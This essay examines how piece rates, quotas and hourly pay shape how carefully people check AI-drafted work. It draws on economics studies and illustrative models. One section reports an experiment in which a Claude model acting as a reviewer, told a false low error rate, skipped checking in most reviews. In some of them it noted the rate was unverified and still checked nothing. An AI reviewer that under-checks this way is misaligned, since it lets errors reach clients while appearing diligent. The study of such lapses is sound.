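# How pay and targets for output volume affect errors in AI-assisted knowledge work

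## Paying for quantity when quality is hard to see

Employers and clients pay for much knowledge work by volume. Translators often earn a rate per word, many doctors earn more when they see more patients, and some newsrooms set a number of stories per day. Much of that work now starts from text, code or figures that an AI system produced and a person has to check. Economists have studied for decades what happens when workers earn more by producing more and quality is hard to see. For AI-assisted work, the question is whether people with pay or targets tied to volume check less, and whether more errors get through as a result. Few researchers have tested this directly, so much of the evidence comes from studies of windshield repair, clock factories and a patent office.

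### One brief at thirty dollars

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) presents a thought experiment about an analyst who prepares one-page briefs with figures from three companies' filings. Writing a brief by hand takes ninety minutes. With an AI draft, the analyst needs thirty-four minutes to check it against the filings and correct two wrong figures, or six minutes to read it through and find it convincing. If each brief paid $30, a price invented here for illustration, the analyst would earn about $53 an hour when checking the drafts, compared with $300 an hour when only reading them through.

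The $30 is a *piece rate*, which is pay per finished unit, such as a word, a note or an article. An *AI draft* is output from an AI system that a person should check before anyone uses it. Most of the twenty-eight-minute difference between the two analysts is *checking time*, the minutes a person spends looking for errors in one draft. The rest is time spent on corrections.

Suppose that, before anyone checks them, 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error that matters, a *draft error rate* of 20 percent. If the analyst finds and corrects the errors in 15 of those drafts, the other five reach the client with an *escaped error*, meaning an error still in the work at handover or publication. The *escape rate*, the share of finished items that contain an escaped error, is then 5 percent. A better AI system lowers the draft error rate, but its effect on the escape rate depends on how much the analyst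 keeps checking. In Lijo's formal model of that choice, a better system can leave the escape rate unchanged.

An analyst may lose almost nothing from an escaped error that does the client great harm. *Exposure* is the loss a worker can expect to bear personally from an escaped error. It equals the chance that someone traces the error to the worker, multiplied by the worker's loss if that happens. If the client traces one wrong figure in twenty and responds by withdrawing $200 of future work, the analyst's exposure is $10 per wrong figure, regardless of how the figure affected the client's decision. The client could raise the chance of tracing with an *audit*, an independent check of a sample of finished items. Or the client could put a *seeded error* in a draft, a known error placed deliberately to measure or reward checking.

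*Overreliance* means accepting AI output when the person's own judgment would have been better. Pay is only one cause. A salaried analyst may approve a draft because they are tired or because it reads well, so an experiment in which people miss errors in AI output is not by itself evidence about pay.

### Rates, quotas and counts

A *volume incentive* is any reward or penalty that depends on the amount of output, such as a piece rate, a quota, or a ranking or review based on counts. These incentives put pressure on workers at different times. An analyst paid a piece rate for each brief gains as much from hurrying the fortieth brief of the week as from hurrying the first. A *quota*, a required number of units per day, week or month, puts pressure on workers who are behind until they reach it. Counts in a performance review are a vaguer incentive because nobody states what a unit is worth,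 and workers have to guess how a manager will compare their totals with their colleagues'. This pressure can be mild, or stronger than under any piece rate if workers believe that those at the bottom of the ranking will lose their jobs.

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines a usage quota at a Chinese medical-device company, using the text and time of every query employees sent to its internal AI assistant. Only 14.8 percent of staff had tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of about 2 percent of monthly pay for repeated ones. Many people tried the assistant for the first time, but few went far beyond the quota. Of those who used it at all, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Queries surged towards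 the end of each month, and about 31 percent of all queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

Headquarters later cut the requirement to 100, and because branches adopted the change at different times, Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced queries by 30 percent. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for about 90 percent of the drop, the number of useful queries barely changed, and monthly sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent. This quota counted use of an AI tool, whereas a volume incentive as defined above counts finished work, and nobody measured errors. Still, the researchers directly observed people in an AI workplace meeting a quota with whatever was easiest to produce. They also note that firms increasingly include AI use in performance evaluations, so some workers now have both their finished work and their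 AI use counted.

### Why quality is hard to observe

Clients usually cannot see every wrong figure in a brief on delivery. If they could, they would send the brief back, and a piece rate would do little harm. A wrong figure has no effect until someone bases a decision on it, which may be months later, when the analyst has moved on and several other people have edited the file. The person who runs into the error is often in another department, or is a customer or a patient, and does not know who checked the brief. Recognising an error may also take the same knowledge as doing the work, in which case a proper inspection costs the client nearly as much as a second brief.

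In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee to the Australian government over a 237-page report with apparent AI-generated errors, including citations of papers that do not exist and a misattributed legal quotation. Fahn and Li recount the episode in an essay for a University of Hong Kong research centre on AI and organisations. Anyone could see the report's length when it arrived, but someone had to look for the cited papers to discover that some did not exist.

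### The multitasking argument

The standard economic account of this imbalance is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier theory mostly treated a job as one activity, in which stronger incentives bring more effort and the employer's main worry is that workers dislike income that varies with luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs with several activities, or one activity with several dimensions, and asked what happens when the employer can measure only some of them. In their simplest example, a production worker paid by the piece may raise volume at the expense of quality if volume is easy to measure and quality is not.

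The strongest version of the argument is Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home-renovation contractor, who divides effort between something the homeowner can measure, such as finishing on time, and something the homeowner cannot, such as attention to detail. The model assumes that the two are equally tiring and that people do not mind working up to a certain amount. For a fixed fee, the contractor will therefore work that much and divide the effort as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the contractor will put all the effort into finishing on time, because time spent on detail earns nothing extra. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without any attention to detail, so the bonus destroys its value. The best contract is therefore a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

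Real workers seldom drop quality altogether. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, set out a gentler version before they tested it. A worker chooses effort on quantity, *e*₁, and effort on quality, *e*₂. Pay is a fixed sum γ plus a rate α for each unit of quantity, and effort has a personal cost C that depends on both. The worker picks the efforts that maximise

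γ + α*e*₁ − C(*e*₁, *e*₂).

The worker does best by raising quantity effort until the burden of one more unit equals the pay rate, α, and raising quality effort until one more unit would start to be a burden. The crucial assumption is that effort on one dimension makes effort on the other more tiring (C₁₂ > 0), so when the worker works faster, taking care becomes a burden sooner. A higher α therefore raises quantity effort and lowers quality effort by C₁₂/C₂₂ times as much, where C₂₂ measures how quickly extra care becomes tiring. Quality effort need not fall to zero, because workers may care about the firm or find it dull to be careless.

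The argument assumes that speed and care compete for a worker's effort. A piece rate does no damage where they don't compete, or where doing the job well is also the fastest way to do it. Otherwise, the employer can find a way to measure quality or weaken the pay for quantity. Holmstrom and Milgrom observed that piece rates were relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms using them often monitored quality carefully.

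They also offered a reason why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In their model, it is safe to tie a contractor's pay closely to output if the contractor owns a lasting asset, because the contractor bears the loss from neglecting it. A freelance writer's asset is presumably a reputation. The reasoning is weaker for a freelancer who corrects AI drafts anonymously, since readers won't connect the errors with a name.

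### Windshields: piece rates with the faults traced

The best-known success of piece rates comes from Safelite, an American company that replaces car windshields. In *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*, a Harvard Business School case by Hall, Lazear and Madigan, the chief executive says that under hourly wages, installers spent only two and a half hours of an eight-hour day on installations, which took about an hour each. During 1994 and 1995, new management moved the workforce to piece rates and guaranteed roughly the old wage to anyone whose piece-rate earnings fell below it.

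Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used company data to measure the result. Output rose by about 20 to 36 percent, depending on what he held constant, and in the published version of the study he reported a rise of 44 percent per worker. More than half of the gain came from the average worker producing more. The rest came from keeping and attracting the most productive installers, who had little reason to stay under a flat hourly wage.

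Those figures measure only quantity. Safelite also had an advantage in controlling quality that few employers of knowledge workers share. According to the website Living Economics, poor work was easy to detect, a computer system linked each job to its installer, and the installer had to fix a faulty job at his own expense. The company would therefore almost certainly trace a bad seal to the installer, who would lose paid time redoing the job. Safelite's experience shows that strong piece rates can work alongside these safeguards, but not how much the safeguards contributed, because no group of installers worked at piece rates without them. Lazear concluded that the choice of pay method matters, not that piece rates are good, and he listed "perhaps higher quality output" among the reasons a firm might keep hourly wages.

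### Clock factories: piece rates with the faults hidden

Hong and colleagues ran an experiment in five factories in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012 to see what workers do when nobody traces faults to them. The 126 workers packed clocks and alarm devices, fitted components into clock modules or did similar simple jobs. Managers recorded how much each person made, but they inspected at most 5 percent of the goods and kept no record of who had made a faulty piece, so workers had almost no chance of being identified as the source of a fault. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked the output and recorded each worker's defects every hour.

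Each worker did some hours of ordinary work, a round with a bonus, and a round with only a letter of encouragement. Half of the workers had the bonus round before the letter round. The bonus paid workers for every unit above an hourly target, which averaged 24 percent above ordinary output. Bonuses came to about 40 percent of base pay. The workers did not know they were in an experiment.

Hourly output was 25.6 percent higher than in ordinary hours under the bonus and 9.4 percent higher with the letter alone, so the money accounts for about 16 percentage points. The defect rate, which is mistakes made divided by mistakes possible, averaged 0.9 percent in ordinary hours, 1.2 percent with the letter and 1.6 percent with the bonus. Compared with each worker's own record, the letter brought no significant rise in defects, even though output rose. The bonus raised the defect rate by 72 percent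 relative to the letter. That percentage deserves some caution because a quarter of the worker-hours had no defects, and the calculation needed a small adjustment to include them. The raw averages are a safer guide to the size of the effect, but the difference between the bonus and letter averages narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Nearly all of the effect came from workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 percent and their defect rate by 97 percent. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 percent more under the bonus, and their defect rate did not change significantly. In the journal version, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) also report a significant trade-off only for the flat-wage workers. In the model, workers on a piece rate have already shifted effort away from quality, so a further bonus has less effort left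 to shift. The result therefore doesn't show that piece-rate workers are careful. Comparing the two groups' ordinary defect rates would not show whether they are, because the tasks differed between factories. Similarly, a researcher who adds a bonus for translators already paid by the word may find no change in errors, even if the piece rate is the reason there are so many.

On paper, the factories came out ahead, because defects were rare enough that output still rose after subtracting them. Subtracting defects works for clocks, where a defect spoils about one clock. But a wrong dose in a medical note or a wrong figure in a board paper can do harm that far exceeds the value of the document, so a small rise in the rate of uncaught errors can outweigh a large rise in output.

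*Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, by Alubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, describes the evidence for the multitasking prediction as mixed, and Hong and colleagues cite it as a case where piece rates produced better quality than a flat wage. Several other field experiments that paid for quantity also found no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues point out that in most of this research, workers knew that someone could see the quality of their work, which may explain why it didn't fall. Two of their comparisons support that explanation. In an earlier experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, a bonus for quantity did not raise defects on tasks whose quality managers could observe. And when an economics journal paid its referees to meet a deadline, their reports came faster and their recommendations, which the editor could link to each referee by name, were as good as before.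 The anonymous reports to authors became slightly shorter.

### Patent examiners: less time to find a reason to refuse

Unlike clock workers, who make the product themselves, patent examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office review documents that somebody else wrote, so their work is closer to checking an AI draft. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, and an examiner who wants to refuse it must find and state a reason. Frakes and Wasserman note that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on the whole process. If an examiner runs out of time before finding a reason, the application goes through.

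The US patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. Each step up in pay cuts the time by 10 to 15 percent, and examiners at the highest level get about half as long as those at the lowest. This works much like a quota, since fewer hours per application mean more applications per week. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them after being promoted.

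The study compares the same examiners before and after promotion, so the result does not simply reflect the office promoting lenient examiners. But promotion also brings other changes, such as greater experience, and an experienced examiner might search less because he or she knows where to look. Concluding that more grants mean more *invalid* patents also requires assuming that examiners with enough time would, on average, have decided correctly. Pay per application did not change either. The study adds evidence from skilled, salaried office work that people who must review more in the same hours find fewer reasons to object, in a setting where an application is approved unless the examiner objects.

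### How an AI draft changes the trade-off

An AI draft also goes through unless someone objects, and it can increase how much a worker gains by not objecting. If the analyst paid $30 a brief had spent the same twenty-eight minutes on checking and correction before AI, as part of the ninety minutes each brief took, skipping that work would have raised hourly earnings from $20 to about $29, a gain of 45 percent. With the AI draft, skipping it raises hourly earnings from $53 to $300, more than fivefold. A lower rate per brief would reduce these amounts but not change the ratios. The fivefold gain assumes that more briefs are waiting. An analyst whose client needs only ten a week gains free time instead of money, which may be less tempting.

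Writing by hand also forced some checking, because the analyst had to open the filing to copy the figure. When a draft already contains the figure, opening the filing becomes a separate step. It is the slowest part of the job and the easiest to skip without anyone noticing.

The client, meanwhile, has lost a rough indicator of quality. Fahn and Li argue that readers could once infer something about the effort behind a document from its length, polish and coherence, but that AI makes these easy to produce while checking remains slow and mostly invisible. If they are right, people whose employers judge them on the number of documents they produce will check too little, because their rewards make that rational. The essay contains no measurements, so it adds a possible mechanism to the older evidence but doesn't test it.

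Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, and give stronger incentives to whoever holds the first. An AI system that writes the draft has in effect taken over the measurable job, which leaves the person with the checking. In their model, a fixed wage is best for that kind of work. It removes the reward for skipping the check but doesn't reward checking, so Holmstrom and Milgrom rely on the assumption that people will do a certain amount of careful work without extra pay.

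## How a worker decides how long to check a draft

Someone who checks an AI draft has to decide when to stop. Each extra minute is less likely to turn up an error, and it delays work on the next draft. Lijo models the decision by weighing the minutes spent checking against the minutes a missed error would take from whoever has to deal with it. The model leaves out pay, which makes it a useful baseline before adding a piece rate or a quota.

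### The search for an error

The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters. If there is one, a worker who looks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ, the Greek letter kappa, is the average time it takes to find an error. The formula comes from the theory of search that B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946. It describes someone who looks steadily with no idea where the error is, so each minute uncovers the same fraction of the errors still hidden. If κ is 5 minutes, five minutes of checking finds 63 percent of errors, ten minutes finds 86 percent and fifteen minutes finds 95 percent.

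The escape rate is the draft error rate, q, multiplied by the chance of missing the error:

q·e^(−V/κ).

If 20 percent of drafts contain an error, ten minutes of checking brings the escape rate down to 2.7 percent.

There is some evidence from medicine that extra time near the end of a check adds little. *Computed tomographic colonography*, a study of radiologists who looked for polyps in bowel scans, compared how long each reader spent on scans they called normal. A 16 percent longer reading time was associated with a detection rate about 1 percent higher. This fits diminishing returns, although the faster readers may also have been more skilled, which would hide some of the benefit of extra time.

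The worker also needs to know what an error costs. In Lijo's example, an error found in time takes 10 minutes to repair and an escaped error costs 600 minutes later on, so catching one saves 590 minutes. Another minute of checking is worth it as long as it saves more than a minute on average. That expected saving equals the current escape rate, divided by κ, times 590. The worker therefore stops when

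escape rate = κ / (600 − 10) = 5 / 590 ≈ 0.85 percent.

### Better drafts, same escape rate

The stopping rule doesn't include the draft error rate, but that rate affects how long the worker checks: about 16 minutes at a rate of 20 percent, about 12 at 10 percent, and about 4 at 2 percent. In all three cases, 0.85 percent of the finished items contain an error. A better AI system therefore saves the worker time but doesn't reduce the number of errors the client receives per hundred items.

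This happens because the worker checks only until the remaining risk is too small to justify another minute, and a better draft starts closer to that point. Once the draft error rate falls below 0.85 percent, checking is not worth doing at all. The client then receives every error the AI system makes, so further improvements to the drafts do reduce the errors that reach the client.

Linking each figure in a draft to the line it was taken from would make errors easier to find. If this cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the escape rate would fall to about 0.42 percent. Lijo predicts that such changes improve quality, while gains in accuracy mostly save time. Nobody has tested this prediction yet.

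This assumes that the worker knows how often the AI system is wrong. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent but the worker believes it is 2 percent. The worker then checks for about 4 minutes instead of 16, and 8.5 percent of items go out with an error instead of 0.85 percent. The worker appears more productive, saving about 12 minutes a draft, but the extra errors later cause a net loss of about 33 minutes on each one. A worker who believes the error rate is ten times its true value wastes much less time, about 7 minutes a draft.

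### AI reviewers with a false track record

Lijo tested how a false error rate affects AI reviewers, using a Claude model from Anthropic. The reviewer received a brief with nine figures taken from three companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking the whole brief saved time on average when the error rate was above 4.5 percent.

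In the model, checking increases gradually with the error rate. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer also checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a 2 percent error rate, three reviews in four had no checks. At 5 percent, just over half covered every line, and at 10 percent and above, all of them did. Partial checks would still have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

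Lijo then told the reviewer that 3 percent of drafts contained an error when the true rate was 30 percent. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, whereas it had made at least one lookup in all 40 when given the true rate. A wrong figure survived in 22.5 percent of the briefs with the false rate and in none with the true rate. Under the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from errors. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the figure survived only when the reviewer didn't look up such a line. A warning to treat claims about the track record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer noted that the 3 percent rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

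The experiment shows that a false figure for the error rate can be enough to stop a reviewer from checking. It involved one model following explicit prices, so it is weak evidence about how people behave. It also could not test whether the rate at which errors escape review stays flat as drafts improve, because a full check of nine lookups always found the error.

### A piece rate in place of the ten hours

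Lijo's careful worker counts all 600 minutes lost to an escaped error, even though someone else usually loses them. A worker who counts only their own losses, say 40 of the 600 minutes, stops checking when the escape rate falls to 5 / (40 − 10), or about 17 percent. At a draft error rate of 20 percent, that worker checks for less than a minute.

A piece rate adds a second reason to stop early, because time spent checking is time not spent on the next paid item. The following figures are invented for illustration and come from no study. An item pays $10. Everything except checking takes 10 minutes per item, including any corrections. One draft in five contains an error, κ is 5 minutes, and there is always another draft waiting. X is the worker's exposure per escaped error, in dollars. The worker picks the checking time that gives the highest net earnings per minute:

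(10 − X·q·e^(−V/κ)) / (10 + V).

| Exposure per escaped error | Best checking time | Escape rate | Net earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | none | 20% | $48 |
| $20 | 1.3 minutes | 15% | $37 |
| $40 | 6.1 minutes | 6% | $28 |
| $100 | 11.9 minutes | 2% | $22 |

The worker with $40 of exposure stops checking at 6.1 minutes because another minute would reduce the expected loss by about 47 cents, the same amount the worker earns in a minute. Below an exposure of about $17, even the first minute of checking saves less than the worker would earn in that time. Requiring workers to redo faulty items for free would not lead them to check drafts here, because redoing an item costs them about $10 of working time.

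Safelite's windshield installers faced a heavier penalty. Lazear reports that they had to redo faulty jobs without pay, and also had to pay for the replacement glass before they received any more paid jobs. Under a second system, when a customer reported a defect, a randomly chosen worker from the same shop did the repair without pay, knowing who had done the original job. If an installer caused too many of these repairs, coworkers pressured them to improve or resign.

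Under a piece rate, a better AI system can raise the escape rate. For the worker with $40 of exposure, cutting the draft error rate from 20 to 10 percent reduces the best checking time from 6.1 minutes to 1.3 and raises the escape rate from about 6 percent to almost 8. Lijo's worker would have kept the escape rate level. This worker checks less because cleaner drafts raise earnings per minute, so each minute of checking costs more in lost pay. The escape rate falls below its original level only when the draft error rate is below about 6 percent, and by then the worker has stopped checking.

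### When a lower rate leaves checking alone

Paying less per item does not necessarily make people hurry. Suppose the $40 of exposure in the same illustration consists of four future items, at $10 each, that the client would withdraw after finding an error. If the rate falls to $6, those four items are worth $24. Another minute of checking now costs 40 percent less in lost earnings but also saves 40 percent less in expected losses, so the worker still checks for 6.1 minutes.

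If the penalty for an error is a fixed sum, a lower pay rate makes the worker check more, because each minute of checking gives up less pay while the penalty stays the same. With a $40 refund for every traced error, cutting the rate from $10 to $6 raises the best checking time from 6.1 to 9.4 minutes and halves the escape rate to 3 percent.

Both results count the whole price of a lost item as the worker's loss, which overstates the client's leverage if the worker can find other work. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, modelled sellers whose customers can judge quality only after buying. A seller with a good reputation can cut quality, save money for a while and then leave the market. Customers can prevent this only by paying more than good quality costs to produce, so that the seller would lose future profit by leaving.

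In Shapiro's simplest case, the premium equals the interest rate multiplied by what the seller saves by cutting quality. If a seller does one job a month, good work costs $10 more than the poorest work that can still be sold, and interest is 1 percent a month, a premium of 10 cents is enough when customers see the quality after a month. If it takes them a year, the premium must be about $1.27. If they discover the quality only one time in twenty, it must be $2. A client who rarely notices errors therefore has to pay a higher premium to get the same care.

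The availability of other work changes the effect of a rate cut. Suppose an escaped error loses the worker eight future items at $10 each, and the worker could replace each with other work paying $5. The worker's exposure is then $40. If the client cuts the rate to $6 and the other work still pays $5, the worker loses only $1 per item, or $8 in total, and checking is no longer worth the time. A 40% rate cut has removed 80% of the value of keeping the client. The rate therefore cancels out only if pay for the other work falls by the same proportion.

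### Income targets and quotas

The calculations so far assume a worker who wants the best return on each minute and is free to choose how much to earn. Many people need a fixed amount to cover their bills, even when the rate per item falls. Suppose a worker needs $240 from an eight-hour day and spends whatever time is left on checking. At $10 an item, the worker must finish 24 items and has 20 minutes for each. Other handling takes 10 of those minutes, which leaves 10 for checking, and the escape rate is 2.7 percent. At $6 an item, the worker must finish 40 items and has 12 minutes for each, so checking time falls to 2 minutes and the escape rate rises to 13.4 percent.

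The number of items with errors rises even more than the error rate, because the worker produces more items. The client receives about one item with an uncaught error every day and a half at the higher pay rate, and more than five a day at the lower one. At the lower rate, the worker could still check each draft for 10 minutes, but the day would last more than thirteen hours. At $5 an item, the worker has no time to check.

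The same cut from $10 to $6 can leave checking unchanged, increase it or nearly eliminate it, depending on whether the worker chooses how many items to do or has to reach a fixed income, and on how the penalty changes. A study that measured only the rate and the errors could find any of these patterns.

A quota of 40 items a day has the same effect as the income target at $6. It leaves 12 minutes per item, 2 of them for checking, whatever the rate. Higher exposure then does little, because a worker who wants to check for 12 minutes has only 2. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output in fields where errors are very costly, similarly argues that motivation does not remove the limit on how much human reviewers can review. In its example, a review agency receives three times as many applications because of AI-assisted development, and harmful approvals rise by half even though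 better screening halves the agency's error rate.

Better drafts help the client under a fixed quota, because the worker has no spare checking time to cut. If the draft error rate falls from 20 to 10 percent while the quota stays at 40 items a day, the escape rate halves, from 13.4 to 6.7 percent. But if the employer responds by raising the quota to 48, the worker loses the remaining 2 minutes of checking time per item and the escape rate rises to 10 percent.

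### Pay by the hour

A worker on an hourly wage loses no pay by checking, since a minute on the current draft pays the same as a minute on the next one. The remaining deterrent is that checking is dull. Suppose a worker would give up 5 cents to avoid a minute of it. With only $20 of exposure, the best checking time is then about 14 minutes and the escape rate is about 1 percent. With the same exposure on the $10 piece rate, the best checking time was 1.3 minutes and the escape rate was 15 percent.

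The comparison makes hourly pay look better than it is, because an employee may stand to lose much less from an error than a freelancer. The employer pays the refund, and dismissal hurts only if the job is better than the next one available. An hourly worker who has nothing to lose and doesn't care about the result has no more reason to check than anyone else.

Employers also rarely leave the pace entirely to the worker. Lazear points out that firms usually combine an hourly wage with a minimum acceptable output and dismiss people who keep falling below it, so hourly pay could count as a form of performance pay. In the illustration, a minimum of three items an hour leaves 10 minutes to check each draft, and a minimum of five leaves 2 minutes, the same as the quota of 40 a day. A single minimum for everyone leaves slow workers the least time to check. At three items an hour, someone who needs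 14 minutes for the other handling instead of 10 has 6 minutes left for checking, which raises the escape rate from 2.7 to 6 percent.

A piece rate with a guaranteed minimum can resemble an hourly wage. Many of Safelite's installers earned no more than their guaranteed wage of about $11 an hour. An installer whose output was well below the level at which piece-rate pay exceeded the guarantee earned nothing extra for one more windshield. Such a guarantee gives the workers least able to afford a slow week less reason to hurry, unless the firm dismisses those who rely on it.

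### Handing over the work without checking

In Lijo's model, the worker always begins with an AI draft. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also let the worker do the task alone. The other two options are to give it to the AI system and check the result, or to give it to the system and accept the result unchecked. Workers know how accurate the system is and choose what is best for themselves. Their employer cares more than they do about success and less about the effort the work takes.

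Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a worker who succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand and an AI system that succeeds 65 percent of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker hands the task to the AI without checking the result, the chance of success falls by 10 percentage points. The worker loses 1.4 points but saves the effort of doing the task. If that effort is worth 2 points, the worker gains 0.6 points overall. The employer loses 2.6 points from the lower chance of success. It counts the worker's saved effort at 30 percent, or 0.6 points, so its net loss is 2 points.

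Whether this worker checks depends mainly on how good they are at finding errors. A poor checker finds too little, even with the first bit of effort, to make checking worthwhile. A good checker finds more with the same effort, and with enough skill both the worker and the employer gain from using the system. The choice can change abruptly at a threshold of skill, so one worker may do the task by hand while another with nearly the same skill gives it to the system.

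A better AI system can make the finished work worse. Suppose a worker who checks poorly succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand, and doing the task by hand takes 1 point of effort. If the system succeeds 65 percent of the time, handing over the task loses 1.4 points through the lower success rate. That is more than the effort saved, so the worker does the task by hand. If the system improves to 70 percent, the loss is only 0.7 points, so the worker hands over the task without checking and the success rate falls to 70 percent. A modest improvement in a worker's checking skill can also make the work worse, by making it attractive to use the system before the worker checks well enough to make up for its errors.

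The model has no piece rate or quota, but Huang and colleagues add a limit on the time or attention available for each task. Some people who would have done the work by hand no longer have enough of either to do so. Those who are poor at checking use AI drafts without checking them, so more workers make choices that leave the employer worse off. A tight quota would have the same effect on anyone who has 12 minutes for a task that takes an hour by hand.

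These numbers were chosen to illustrate what can happen. Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all fourteen possible findings in 17 cases. With access to the AI output, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI system alone matched them in 14. In the model's terms, the clinician caught about 9 percent of the system's errors. The two-case difference in the clinician's results could easily be chance, and the exercise shows how to fit the model but doesn't test whether it is right.

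### When the assumptions fail

Workers seldom know the draft error rate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people judged whether language models' answers to multiple-choice questions were right, and they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The standard explanations that came with the answers did not let them tell right answers from wrong ones. In Lijo's model, overestimating accuracy leads directly to less checking and more escaped errors.

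Learning the true rate takes more work than most employers would expect. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is below 0.85 percent. A worker under a quota is unlikely to check that many, and may become confident after a few dozen error-free drafts, which are far too few to justify it.

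The model also assumes that rare errors are as easy to find as common ones, but people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment on an online platform where people label medical images. They kept the share of images showing abnormal cells at 20 percent but varied how often such cells appeared in the images used for feedback. People who saw a more balanced mix in the feedback missed fewer abnormal cells. If the same holds for AI drafts, each improvement in the system would make the remaining errors harder to catch per minute of checking, and a careful worker's escape rate would rise instead of staying level. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people who searched images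 for target letters also became more likely to accept a false detection as the system marking the letters grew more accurate.

A draft may contain several errors. If it has three, each as hard to find as the single error in the model, ten minutes of checking misses at least one in 35 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for a draft with one error. But finding a first error may prompt the worker to look harder. In Lijo's model, the worker also sets a checking time in advance and reads the whole draft. If the worker instead stops at the first error, the escape rate rises slightly as the AI system improves, from 0.60 percent when the draft error rate is 30 percent to 0.84 percent when it is 2 percent.

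The exact results also depend on the formula that relates checking time to errors found. When Lijo replaced the exponential formula with two others, a careful worker's escape rate no longer stayed constant as drafts improved. Excessive trust still never led to more checking or fewer escaped errors. That prediction holds whenever more checking time finds at least as many errors, so it is safer to rely on than the constant escape rate.

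The largest omission is that many people dislike letting errors through even when nobody will find out. The piece-rate illustration can include this pride by adding it to the worker's exposure. A worker who would lose $20 from an escaped error, and would pay another $20 to avoid the embarrassment of having missed it, behaves like someone with $40 of exposure. Checking time rises from 1.3 to 6.1 minutes, and the escape rate falls from 15 to 6 percent. Pride keeps its value when the client cuts the rate, so it protects against errors better than the prospect of future work does, but it doesn't give a worker under a quota more time to check.

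People's accounts of working with AI partly support the idea that they choose how closely to check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said it depended on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system. One called the problem a matter of discipline. But participants did not notice some lapses when they happened, so those lapses were not choices. One person began checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. A higher penalty can influence people who are deciding whether to check, but it may have little effect if they believe they have already checked.

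## Experiments on pay, targets and checking

Experiments on how people use AI suggestions rarely pay participants more for finishing more work. Those that vary pay mostly reward correct answers, so they show how people respond when their pay depends on accuracy, not how they respond to a piece rate or a quota. The closest to a piece rate is an experiment with a five-minute limit that paid a few pence for each correct answer.

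### Paying for each correct label

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start with a rule for when it is rational to accept an AI system's answer without working on the problem. Let *a* be the chance that the AI's answer is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone. A right answer earns R, a wrong one costs L, and working it out takes effort worth c to the person. Accepting then earns *a*R − (1 − *a*)L on average. Working alone earns *h*R − (1 − *h*)L − c. Accepting is at least as good when

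*a* ≥ *h* − c / (R + L).

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one earns nothing, and avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 80 percent of the time alone gains most by accepting the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 63 percent chance of being right. Between 63 and 80 percent, this person accepts an answer that is less likely to be right than their own. The example assumes they know exactly how accurate both are, so better information about the AI system would not change the choice.

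Raising the reward to 12 pence moves the threshold from 63 to 72 percent, provided the effort still costs a penny. Under a time limit it may cost more, because working something out mainly takes time from other items, and that time is worth twice as much when every item pays twice as much. If so, c and R both double and the threshold stays at 63 percent. The pay rate also cancelled out in the checking model when the penalty for an error was the loss of future items at the same rate.

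Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people through Prolific, an online platform for recruiting paid study participants. Each person had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the AI's suggested category and its confidence, from very low to very high. Participants could accept the suggestion or choose a category themselves. People usually do better than the AI on ten of the images, worse on another ten, and about equally well on the rest. One group of 60 earned £1 for taking part plus 6 pence for every correct label, including labels suggested by the AI.

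This resembles a piece rate because accepting a suggested label took one click and left more time for the next image. But participants earned nothing for a wrong label, whereas a client who pays $30 a brief also pays for briefs with wrong figures, at least until someone notices. These participants therefore had more reason to be careful than most people on piece rates.

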